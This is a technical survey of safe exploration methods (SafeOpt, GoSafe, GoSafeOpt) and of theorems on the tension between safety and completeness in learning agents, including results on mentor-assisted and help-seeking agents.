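Decisions 9 to 12 form a second safe region that the learner can't reach from the seed. A kernel-based rule has the same difficulty. Tokmak and colleagues write the reachability operator with the RKHS norm in place of L and with a distance derived from the kernel,

d_k(x, x′) = √( k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′) ).

With a squared exponential kernel of variance 1, no function in the space exceeds its own norm. If the threshold is 0, a step can therefore reach only points within a kernel distance of 1, or about 1.18 length scales, however safe the starting point is.

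*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for methods that certify directly with GP error bars. Far from all measurements, the kernel's covariances with them are close to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior, with a mean near 0 and a large standard deviation. Such methods can't certify a decision there unless the threshold is so low that the prior alone passes the test. With that exception, the theorem gives a radius around the data beyond which they never certify a decision.

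In Li and colleagues' example, the radius is 0.563, or about 4.5 length scales, with ten measurements, a noise variance of 0.01, a threshold of 0 and a margin of two standard deviations. The two safe regions are more than 0.7 apart, which is farther than this radius. But the radius grows with the number of measurements. The same formula gives about 0.72 for 100 measurements, so the theorem does not rule out a long run crossing the gap. The theorem describes the worst case, however, and Li and colleagues observe that the explorable region is smaller in practice.

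To help exploration reach separate safe regions, Li and colleagues add data from a related task, such as a simulation or an earlier engine of the same type. They model both tasks with one GP, so safe results in the old task raise confidence about the same inputs in the new one. On a standard two-dimensional test function, their method found both safe regions in every run, while the single-task method always stayed in one. On random two-dimensional functions, their method found about 2.7 to 3 regions on average, compared with 1.3 for the single-task method. The tests suited the method, because Li and colleagues kept only problems in which each separate safe region had a safe counterpart in the old data. If the tasks are unrelated, the old data may not help and may even make the model worse.

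Safe regions are not always separate, either. On a two-input engine problem, the single-task method eventually covered the entire safe area, though it needed more trials. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* can also cross a gap because it certifies safety by upper confidence bounds, but its safety guarantee is much weaker.

### GoSafe: watching the trial and intervening

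SafeOpt treats a trial as a black box, choosing the controller settings and receiving their performance and safety values afterwards. But a robot trial takes time, and a computer can monitor the robot's state (such as its position and velocity) and take over before anything breaks. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this monitoring to try settings that the learner has not certified as safe.

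GoSafe certifies pairs consisting of a controller setting and a starting state. A pair is safe if the setting, switched on in that state, keeps the system safe from then on. The algorithm works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it can neither enlarge the set of certified settings nor improve its estimate of the best one.
2. It starts trials from other states as well, still using only certified pairs, to learn from which states it can recover and with which settings.
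3. It tries an uncertified setting from a certified starting state. If the system reaches the border of the states from which it knows how to recover, GoSafe switches to a setting certified for that state, called the backup policy.

If a trial in the third stage ends without a switch to the backup, the new setting was safe. GoSafe adds it to the certified set and returns to the first stage to explore around it. If the backup took over, the setting may still have been safe, so GoSafe reconsiders it whenever the known recovery region has grown enough.

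In the 13-decision example, a learner that has finished exploring decisions 0 to 7 might try decision 8, have to intervene, and then try decision 10. If the system stays in recoverable states throughout the trial of decision 10, the learner adds that decision to the certified set. It can then reach decision 12, which has a value of 3.0, by ordinary steps.

GoSafe's safety theorem gives the usual joint guarantee, covering every state in every trial. Its optimality theorem uses a larger reachable set, which also contains settings that the system can run from start to finish without touching the border. GoSafe converges to within ε of the best setting in this set. It finds the best safe setting overall only if that setting's trajectory stays inside the recoverable region, the states from which a known controller can recover.

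Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, tuning two gains between 0 and 1. Both the pole and the arm had to stay within 90 degrees of their reference positions. The first stage took 20 iterations and the second took 100. In the third, the backup policy ended most trials early, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller. A constrained optimizer that tolerates failures found a similar controller in 28 iterations with ten failures in one run, and in 18 iterations with seven failures in another. On this pendulum, GoSafe needed more than 100 additional trials for a small gain, and its main advantage over the constrained optimizer was that the pole never dropped.

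### GoSafeOpt: backup policies from ordinary trials

The second stage of GoSafe has to explore a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond about three state dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes this grid. The system's future depends only on its current state and the controller (the Markov property), so a controller setting that has completed a safe trial is a valid backup for every state the system passed through in that trial, however the system gets there. GoSafeOpt therefore stores every measured state from its safe trials with the setting that produced it.

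It first runs SafeOpt until the certified set stops growing and the relevant uncertainties are below ε. Then it picks the most uncertain setting outside the set and starts a trial. At each measurement of the state x, the trial may continue only if some stored pair (aₛ, xₛ) satisfies

ℓ(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ ( ‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ )

for every safety function. Here ℓ(aₛ) is the lower confidence bound on the safety margin of setting aₛ, Lₓ limits how fast this margin changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. If no pair passes, GoSafeOpt switches to the stored setting with the largest remaining margin.

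Suppose there is a single stored pair, with ℓ = 0.5, Lₓ = 2 and Ξ = 0.05. The trial may continue while the state is within 0.20 of xₛ. At the next measurement the distance can be at most 0.25, so the margin is still at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. The backup can therefore still keep the system safe when the test first fails. Without Ξ in the formula, the state could move past the last recoverable point between two measurements.

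However, this method requires more assumptions than SafeOpt. The user must know Lₓ and Ξ and be able to measure the state at short intervals. The safety function must be the lowest value of some quantity along the trajectory, such as the distance to an obstacle. A limit on total energy use does not qualify, because a trial could stay within the limit both before and after the switch but exceed it overall. The basic method also assumes a fixed starting state and exact state measurements, though Sukhija and colleagues show how to allow for noise with a larger Ξ and an additional failure probability. Some problems, such as film recommendation, have no intermediate state that someone could monitor and intervene in.

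Under these assumptions, GoSafeOpt has the same joint safety guarantee as GoSafe. Under its optimality theorem, it also gets within ε of the best safe setting if that setting becomes "discoverable" during the run, meaning that ordinary reachability steps lead to it from settings already certified. With SafeOpt, the best setting is either discoverable at the start or never. GoSafeOpt can make it discoverable by reaching the region that contains it, and will eventually do so if some setting in that region has a trajectory that stays entirely near stored safe states. Sukhija and colleagues argue that good controllers usually visit states similar to those visited by other safe controllers. This is plausible for robots, but a user can't verify it before the search.

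The experiments used a robot arm with seven joints and a practical version of the algorithm. This version limits the number of trials in each stage and checks a simpler switching condition, so the optimality guarantee no longer holds. In one simulated task, the arm had to reach a target position, and the learner tuned two parameters in 20 runs of 200 iterations. A grid search, possible only in simulation, showed two separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid. SafeOpt barely improved on its initial controller because the seed set already contained nearly the best setting in its region, but such a search is still complete under the formal definition.

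In that task, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, or about four violations in 4,000, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. All the violations occurred during local exploration and none during the jumps. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region. In a second simulated task with four parameters, neither method had a violation, and GoSafeOpt again found better controllers. A constrained optimizer matched GoSafeOpt's performance but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

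On the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned three gains for following a path past a wall, in three runs of 50 iterations. The computer measured the state 250 times per second and checked the switching condition 100 times per second. When a trial steered the arm towards the wall, the backup policy turned it away, and no run violated the safety constraints. GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt built for larger parameter spaces. Its controller also tracked the path more accurately than the manufacturer's reference controller, with two gains at 1.2 times the reference value, the highest the search allowed. Nobody has shown that this task has separate safe regions, so the advantage over SafeOpt may come from crossing a single region faster within the 50 iterations.

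## Why no method is safe and complete without assumptions

Every method with a joint safety guarantee so far assumes a seed set and a limit on how the unknown functions can behave. An example with two functions is enough to prove that, without such assumptions, no learner can be both safe and complete beyond its seeds.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and a learner has tried decisions 1 to 7, all of them feasible. Let f_A and f_B be functions that match everywhere except at decision 8 and never exceed 3 elsewhere. At decision 8, f_A reaches its maximum of 5, while f_B is −5. Until the learner tries decision 8, its measurements follow the same distribution on both functions, so it behaves the same way on both. Let p be the probability that it ever tries decision 8. On f_B, it violates the constraint with probability p. On f_A, the probability that it never tries the best decision is 1 − p. It could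 still recommend decision 8 without trying it, but it would then recommend it equally often on f_B, where it is infeasible. The failure probabilities on the two functions therefore add up to at least 1. A learner that fails on f_B only 1% of the time fails on f_A at least 99% of the time, however many measurements it takes elsewhere.

The argument assumes that both functions are possible, that the learner can discover the value of decision 8 only by trying it, that a single violation counts as failure, and that the learner must find the best safe decision overall. If the learner instead has to find just the reachable optimum, the contradiction disappears, but the goal can become trivial. When nothing links the values of different decisions, trying the seeds cannot show that any other decision is safe, so the reachable set contains only the seeds, and a learner that just compares them is safe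 and complete.

### Continuity is not enough

A continuous function that is above the threshold at one point stays above it nearby, but continuity alone doesn't determine how near. Suppose a seed at 0 has the value 1 and the learner is considering a decision at distance 0.01. A straight line from 1 down to −1 over that distance is continuous, with a slope of −200. For any smaller distance, a steeper line does the same. The learner also can't assume that the decisions between two measured safe points are safe, because the function may dip below the threshold between them. A known Lipschitz constant gives a distance from a safe point within which the function must stay above the threshold.

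On a finite set of decisions, every function is Lipschitz continuous for some L, so assuming Lipschitz continuity rules out nothing unless L is specified. Similarly, Sui and colleagues note that every function on a finite set has a finite RKHS norm if the kernel is universal, meaning flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, so a learner needs a stated bound on the norm.

A limit L on the slope doesn't help the learner choose a safe first trial either. The constant functions 1 and −1 both have slope zero, so even L = 0 allows both, and any first trial is infeasible if the true function is −1. The learner needs a seed, or some other knowledge about actual values, before it can use L.

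### Agents that must succeed in any computable environment

The two-function argument applies when someone has imposed a safety constraint. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result for agents that only try to earn reward. At each step the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any computable probability distribution over observations and rewards given the whole history. It may change over time, and it never restarts.

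Let V^π(h) be the expected discounted future reward of policy π after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero. For example, an agent might choose between two slot machines that pay 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3. If it learns which is better but still plays the worse one at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it is weakly optimal because those steps become rare, but not strongly optimal because the gap reappears at each of them.

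Such agents exist, at least as mathematical constructions. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent called Inq is strongly optimal if it gives little weight to rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value does not approach 1, so the agent never settles permanently into near-maximal reward. An event is called accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable recipe of k actions would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some ε above zero. For example, falling is accessible infinitely often to a robot that passes a staircase every day if driving three steps to the left there would make it fall with a probability of at least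 1%. If no such situation keeps recurring, the event has become inaccessible.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under No Heaven, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. For weakly optimal agents, the event either happens or stops being "regularly" accessible, meaning that it is no longer accessible in a positive share of all steps. The paper's title comes from applying this to the agent's own destruction. Either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible, and in the second case they describe it as incapacitated.

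### Why the agent must try everything

The proof again compares two environments that have looked the same so far. Suppose the agent runs some one-step recipe only n − 1 times in a recurring situation and then never again. Consider a second environment that matches the true one until the nth run of the recipe and gives maximal reward forever after. This environment is computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal in it too. But the agent never makes the nth run, so its history has the same distribution in both environments. Whenever the situation recurs in the second environment, the optimal value is 1, since one more run would bring maximal reward forever. The No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's own value below 1 by a margin. The gap therefore doesn't vanish, which contradicts strong optimality. Induction extends the result to recipes of any length.

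So the agent runs every recipe infinitely often, including the one that takes the robot down the stairs. If each run of that recipe destroys the robot with probability at least 1%, the robot's chance of surviving 459 runs is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

An agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has almost nothing to gain from another environment, so no Heaven is needed. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) studies a setting with infinitely many actions and no upper bound on rewards, and proves that no policy that ever stops exploring is optimal.

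More recent agents have the same difficulty. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that an agent called AIQI eventually comes within ε of the optimal value if its predictors include the true one. AIQI takes a random action at a constant rate, which the theorem limits to ε(1 − γ)/10, where γ is the discount factor. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is at most one step in 10,000. This exploration is rare but never ends, so any short sequence of actions that remains available will eventually occur by chance. The agent can't simply drop the randomness, because no deterministic policy is strongly optimal to within any ε below 1/4, according to a 2011 result that Kim and Lee cite.

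### What the theorem leaves open

Asymptotic optimality is a strange standard of success because V* is calculated from the agent's current history. An agent in a trap where every action earns zero has a gap of zero, so it counts as optimal. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a serious weakness, since an agent that knew the best policy from the start might have taken a different path and earned far more. For Cohen and colleagues, it makes the result more striking, because an agent must take fatal risks even to meet a standard that ignores all past mistakes. Asymptotic optimality is also a poor definition of completeness, because a destroyed agent can meet it.

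The proof covers a very large class of environments and relies on some of the strangest. One commenter on Cohen's forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, objected that the class includes universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow, and that a sensible agent needn't explore in case they do. Cohen replied that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection does make the theorem less relevant to the problems in this field, because a quadrotor's response to a pair of gains doesn't become perfect on the thousandth attempt. If the function is fixed and the noise is limited, a learner needs only finitely many trials of each decision. But it may still need at least one, and a single trial can crash the vehicle.

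*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) shows how much a fixed environment helps. The paper considers slot machines, some of which are unsafe. Its rule detects every unsafe machine with probability 1 in a finite expected number of rounds, if the user accepts that the rule will sometimes discard a safe one. The number of unsafe plays is then bounded, but not zero.

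The theorem also uses a stricter standard than finding the reachable optimum. An asymptotically optimal agent must match the best policy from its current position, even if finding that policy requires actions that nobody could have certified as safe beforehand. In the example with 13 decisions, SafeOpt ends at a value of 2.4 although a safe decision with value 3.0 exists, so it is not asymptotically optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

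The conclusion also gives no time scale, so destruction may come long after anyone would have switched the agent off. "Incapacitated" is also a loaded word for the alternative, because destruction becomes inaccessible even if someone only fences off the stairs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word would not suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world would lose a great deal of other capacity if it lost every opportunity for self-destruction.

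### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other state with probability 1 under a suitable policy. If a broken robot has a 1% chance of being repaired each day, it is out of use for 100 days on average, and over a long enough run that loss hardly matters. Ergodicity excludes the case where the robot can never be repaired and the loss is permanent.

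Cohen and colleagues say their result partly justifies assuming that the world is ergodic, because it shows how poor an agent's prospects are without that assumption. But they also argue that methods that rely on it are unreliable in the real world. A method designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, whereas a method designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in a world with traps, because it ignores them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead restricts the agent to policies that probably allow it to return from wherever they lead, which may exclude the best exploration strategy.

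Another option is to let the agent stop exploring. AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, may do this. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified version. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, except that with prior probability 1/2 it gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If it still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops and would never discover rewards that start at step 200.

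In the forum discussion, someone asked why the paper doesn't just recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so knowing only that an agent is Bayes-optimal gives us little idea of how much it will explore or learn. A Bayes-optimal agent strikes some balance between learning and safety, but it may not be the right one.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

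Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. At each step it either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. The probability of deferring to the mentor is

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) Vₘ,ₖ},

where m runs over all positive whole numbers and k from 0 to m − 1. Vₘ,ₖ is the amount of information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain by following the mentor for m steps, and η is a constant. The weights add up to 1, so β is a valid probability. Because recent estimates continue to count, Mentee has a chance of following the mentor for a whole stretch of m steps, which it may need in order to learn anything.

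Mentee has two guarantees if its horizon is bounded and its prior has finite entropy and includes both the true environment and the mentor's policy. First, β tends to zero with probability 1. A prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn, but Mentee would gain infinite information if β kept returning to some fixed positive level. Second, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it would detect if its own policy earned less.

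Neither guarantee ensures safety. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee may still reach a destructive state while exploiting if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. The second guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current history, so it still holds if Mentee is in a trap that the mentor couldn't escape either.

The experiment placed Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers at least five moves from the start, and traps that, once entered, give a reward of −30 forever. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq and two weakly optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison mainly shows how valuable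 the mentor's knowledge was, since the other agents had no access to it.

### Later results on asking for help

An agent that can ask a mentor for help may still cause a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives a series of inputs and, for each one, chooses an action or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes these chances. The paper proves that if the share of inputs on which the agent asks for help tends to zero, the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would and the agent knows a Lipschitz constant for these chances.

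The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025%. If the agent faces a million inputs and asks 1,000 questions, it must guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong. It therefore takes about 450,000 small risks, and its chance of surviving them all is about 0.001%.

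The guarantee holds again if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent then asks for help whenever an input is too far from those it has already asked about. As the number of rounds grows, the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, and the fraction of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero.

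In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where their actions change the state. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and makes a separate run. If the agent enters a permanent trap while the mentor enters a permanent heaven, the whole difference in reward counts as the agent's loss. Neither asymptotic optimality nor Mentee's guarantee would count all of it. They prove that both the average loss per step and the rate at which the agent asks questions tend to zero.

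Convergence is slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions the agent asks its mentor in T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. For a million steps, this gives about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how far a new state is from familiar ones, a requirement Plaut and colleagues compare to a major open problem in machine learning. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it is weak if the mentor is mediocre. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Kosoy that can do better than its mentor. The agent's reward becomes asymptotically optimal if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, but this result requires finitely many states and hypotheses.

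### Assumptions that restore both guarantees

Ergodicity restores only completeness, because it lets an agent recover from violations but doesn't prevent them. To guarantee both safety and completeness, the agent needs a way to judge an untried action before taking it, or a reliable way to back out if the action starts to go wrong.

Such judgements can come from a safe mentor or from similarity between situations. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) transfers what the agent has learned about one state and action to similar ones, and requires a safe path back before the agent tries anything new. It proves that the agent doesn't get stuck while a safe action with such a path remains at the edge of its known region. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) relies on a conservative policy, known before learning starts, that takes over when the agent's model is too uncertain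 to rule out a violation. GoSafe's backup policies serve the same purpose.

For single decisions, the usual assumptions are a feasible seed set and a numerical limit on the function's slope or norm. Suppose the slope limit is L = 1 in the example with f_A and f_B, and decision 7 has the value 1.2. The value at decision 8 must then lie between 0.2 and 2.2, which rules out both functions and certifies decision 8. If no certified decision has enough margin to certify decision 8, the learner doesn't try it, and the reachable optimum excludes it.

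## How SafeOpt is proved both safe and complete

SafeOpt obtains both guarantees from a feasible seed set, a slope limit L and a bound on the RKHS norm of f. Safety follows from the induction on certified sets, which works however the algorithm chooses among certified decisions. Completeness depends on how it chooses, so most of the proof is about which decision it tries next.

### One round of the algorithm

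In the 2015 version, D is finite and f is both the objective and the safety function. Each round has five steps:

1. For every decision x, compute the GP interval μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x) and intersect it with all earlier intervals for x. The result runs from ℓₜ(x) to uₜ(x) and has width wₜ(x).
2. Add to the certified set Sₜ every x′ for which some certified x satisfies ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Collect the possible maximizers Mₜ, which are the certified decisions whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in Sₜ.
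4. Collect the possible expanders Gₜ, which are the certified decisions x with uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′.
5. Try the widest member of Mₜ and Gₜ together.

The intersection in step 1 ensures that lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise, so the certified set never shrinks. Intersecting the intervals does not reduce the confidence level, because if every interval for x contains f(x), so does their intersection.

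Take the example with 13 decisions, where the threshold is 0, L is 1 and the seed is decision 1. Suppose SafeOpt has certified decisions 0 to 3 and has these intervals:

| Decision | Interval | Width | Possible maximizer | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.2, 0.7] | 0.5 | no | no |
| 1 | [1.1, 1.3] | 0.2 | no | no |
| 2 | [1.45, 1.7] | 0.25 | yes | no |
| 3 | [0.8, 1.4] | 0.6 | no | yes |

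The highest lower bound is 1.45, and only decision 2 could still exceed it. The nearest uncertified decision is 4, at distance 1 from decision 3 and distance 2 from decision 2, so only decision 3 has an upper bound high enough to certify it. SafeOpt tries decision 3 because its interval is wider than decision 2's. It ignores decision 0, even though that interval is twice as wide as decision 2's, because a better estimate of its value would neither improve the answer nor enlarge the certified set. Once the lower bound at decision 3 reaches 1, SafeOpt certifies decision 4.

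### The 2015 theorem

Sui and colleagues assume that f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, that its squared RKHS norm is at most B, and that every seed is feasible. The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, and never exceeds σ in size. The scaling factor is

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ).

Let x̂ₜ be the certified decision with the highest lower bound in round t, and let t\* be the smallest positive whole number for which

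t\* / (β_{t\*} γ_{t\*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).

Here R̄₀(S₀) is the reachable set for ε = 0, and the bars around it denote its size. For any ε > 0 and δ between 0 and 1, the theorem states that the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t ≥ 1;
- f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f\*_ε − ε in every round t ≥ t\*.

SafeOpt never uses ε, so a user can run it without choosing a tolerance. A user who does choose one can stop once every width in Mₜ and Gₜ is at most ε, because x̂ₜ then already has the promised accuracy.

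### The proof in outline

The 2015 paper sketches the argument, and Berkenkamp and colleagues write it out in full for several constraints. The argument assumes that every interval contains the true value in every round. The choice of β guarantees this with probability at least 1 − δ, a guarantee that relies on the norm bound, the kernel and the noise assumption. Safety then follows from the earlier induction, which also needs feasible seeds and a correct L.

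The completeness proof divides the run into stages, each a stretch of rounds in which the certified set stays the same. Within a stage, upper bounds can only fall and the highest lower bound can only rise, so Mₜ and Gₜ can lose members but not gain any. SafeOpt always tries the widest member, so the width of the decision it tries never increases during a stage.

Information gain limits how long these widths can stay large. The width in round j is at most 2√βⱼ σⱼ₋₁(xⱼ), and the measurement there yields ½ log(1 + σ⁻²σⱼ₋₁²(xⱼ)) of information. If the prior variance is at most 1, the posterior variance σⱼ₋₁²(xⱼ) is at most 2/log(1 + σ⁻²) times that information. All the measurements together yield at most γₜ, so the squared widths add up to at most

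4βₜ · 2γₜ / log(1 + σ⁻²) = C₁βₜγₜ.

In a stage that began at round t₀, the latest width is the smallest of the t − t₀ widths so far, and hence

wₜ(xₜ) ≤ √( C₁βₜγₜ / (t − t₀) ).

This step uses the kernel but none of the measured values, so the error bars would shrink just as fast around a wrong prediction.

After about C₁βγ/ε² rounds in the same stage, every possible maximizer and expander has a width of at most ε. Suppose part of the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀) is still uncertified. Then some uncertified x′ is one reachability step from a certified x, so that

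f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If there were no such pair, the reachability operator would add nothing to the certified set, which would already contain all of R̄_ε(S₀). If there is one, x passes the test for a possible expander because uₜ(x) ≥ f(x), and its width is at most ε. Its lower bound is therefore at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′. So either the certified set grows or it already covers the reachable set. This step requires both ends of the band to be valid, but it doesn't require L to be correct, as long as the algorithm and the reachability operator use the same L. An L that is too small makes the search unsafe but not incomplete, because the benchmark then includes decisions that the true slope doesn't justify.

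The number of stages is finite because D is finite. Valid lower bounds never exceed f, so every decision SafeOpt certifies lies in R̄₀(S₀). Each new stage adds at least one decision, and a final stage may be needed to determine which certified decision is best. This gives the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 in the theorem.

The answer, x̂ₜ, is then within ε of the best decision in the final set. Call that best decision x\*. Its upper bound is at least f(x\*), and no valid lower bound in the set exceeds f(x\*), so x\* is a possible maximizer and its width is at most ε. Its lower bound is therefore at least f(x\*) − ε. The lower bound of x̂ₜ is at least as high, so f(x̂ₜ) is also at least f(x\*) − ε.

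### Safe searches that stall

Safe-UCB has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt, but it can get stuck at decision 2 in this example. It is not required to reduce uncertainty about possible expanders, so the argument that the safe set must grow does not apply to it.

How much this matters depends on the relation between objective and constraint. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) restricted another ordinary optimizer, max-value entropy search, to certified decisions. This optimizer tries the decision expected to reveal most about the objective's maximum value. On 50 random functions that served as both objective and constraint, it did as well as SafeOpt after 100 iterations. The maximum often seemed likely to lie at the edge of the certified set, so the optimizer expanded the set while searching for the maximum. When the objective and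 the constraint were independent random functions, it did very poorly.

The 2015 experiments used a single function as both the objective and the safety measure, which makes them fairly favorable to Safe-UCB. The synthetic tests used 100 functions with 100 seeds each, and each algorithm ran for 100 iterations per seed. The functions came from the same GP the algorithms used as their model, and Sui and colleagues estimated L from the gradients of other samples. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB rarely tried a value below the threshold, while GP-UCB often did.

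For the film test, they used a data set of ratings by 943 people for 1,682 films. They summarized each film by 20 numbers learned from some of the users, and modelled a new user's ratings with a linear kernel on those numbers. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated. All three found a top-rated film quickly because ratings take only five values, so it was more useful to compare how much of the reachable set they explored in 300 rounds. SafeOpt explored slightly more than Safe-UCB. If the run ended at the first safety violation, GP-UCB stopped much earlier than either. For the user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold.

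The spinal stimulation data gave similar results. The team fitted a squared exponential kernel to the recorded responses and again ran 300 rounds. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe electrode configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set and triggered almost the same average muscle activity. Safe-UCB did nearly as well as SafeOpt on this real data, but there is no guarantee that it always will.

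### Several constraints

SafeOpt-MC, the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues developed for the quadrotor, treats the objective f and the constraints g₁, …, g_q as one function with an extra input that selects which of them it returns. A single GP and a single norm bound B then cover all of them. A decision must pass the Lipschitz test for every constraint to enter the certified set, but a certified decision counts as a possible expander if it could help certify a new decision for at least one constraint. The possible maximizers depend only on f. In each round, the algorithm tries the candidate with the widest interval for any of the functions.

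The theorem keeps its form, with two changes. Each trial now produces q + 1 measurements, so γ must allow for (q + 1)t measurements after t trials. The scaling factor also uses the 2017 work of Chowdhury and Gopalan:

√βₜ = B + 4σ √( γ₍q₊₁₎₍t₋₁₎ + 1 + log(1/δ) ).

Here B bounds the norm itself, and the noise need not be bounded, since σ now limits only how heavy its tails are.

The quadrotor flights used a simplified version that certifies decisions as safe directly from the GP's error bars, without the Lipschitz constant L. If the error bars are scaled properly, this version is still provably safe, but Berkenkamp and colleagues could not prove that it explores the whole reachable set.

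A second series of flights shows why a safety function separate from the objective is necessary. The team tuned the time constant and damping ratio of a nonlinear controller, at first constraining only the tracking error. The algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings, which tracked the target well but amplified the measurement noise, and a serious crash ended the experiment. The theorem could not have prevented this, because those settings met the constraint as written. After the team added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and found that more damping allowed a slightly faster response.

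SafeOpt-MC can also use what it learns under some conditions when it faces new ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues added flying speed to the kernel as a context, an input that affects the results but that the learner doesn't choose. The quadrotor first learned to fly a circle of one metre radius at 1 metre per second. The team then raised the speed in steps, each time to the highest value for which the model still certified some controller, and reached 1.8 metres per second without a violation. The guarantees still hold with contexts if every context that comes up has at least one certified decision.

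### How many trials the theorem allows

The reachable set {0, …, 7} in the example has eight members, so |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 = 9. Let ε = 0.1, σ = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose for simplicity that γ stays at 5. Then C₁ = 8/log 101 = 1.73, and the condition in the theorem becomes

t\* ≥ 1.73 × 9/0.01 × 5 × β = 7,800 β.

With the 2015 scaling factor, β = 2 + 1,500 log³(20t), the smallest solution is about 3 × 10¹¹ trials, which would take more than 9,000 years at one trial per second. The band extends about 200 standard deviations to either side of the mean in the first round, and about 6,200 by the end.

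With the later factor, √β = 1 + 0.4√(5 + 1 + log 20) = 2.2 and β = 4.84, so the bound falls to about 38,000 trials. For five-second quadrotor flights, that is 52 hours in the air. The improvement comes entirely from a better analysis of the confidence band, since the algorithm is otherwise the same.

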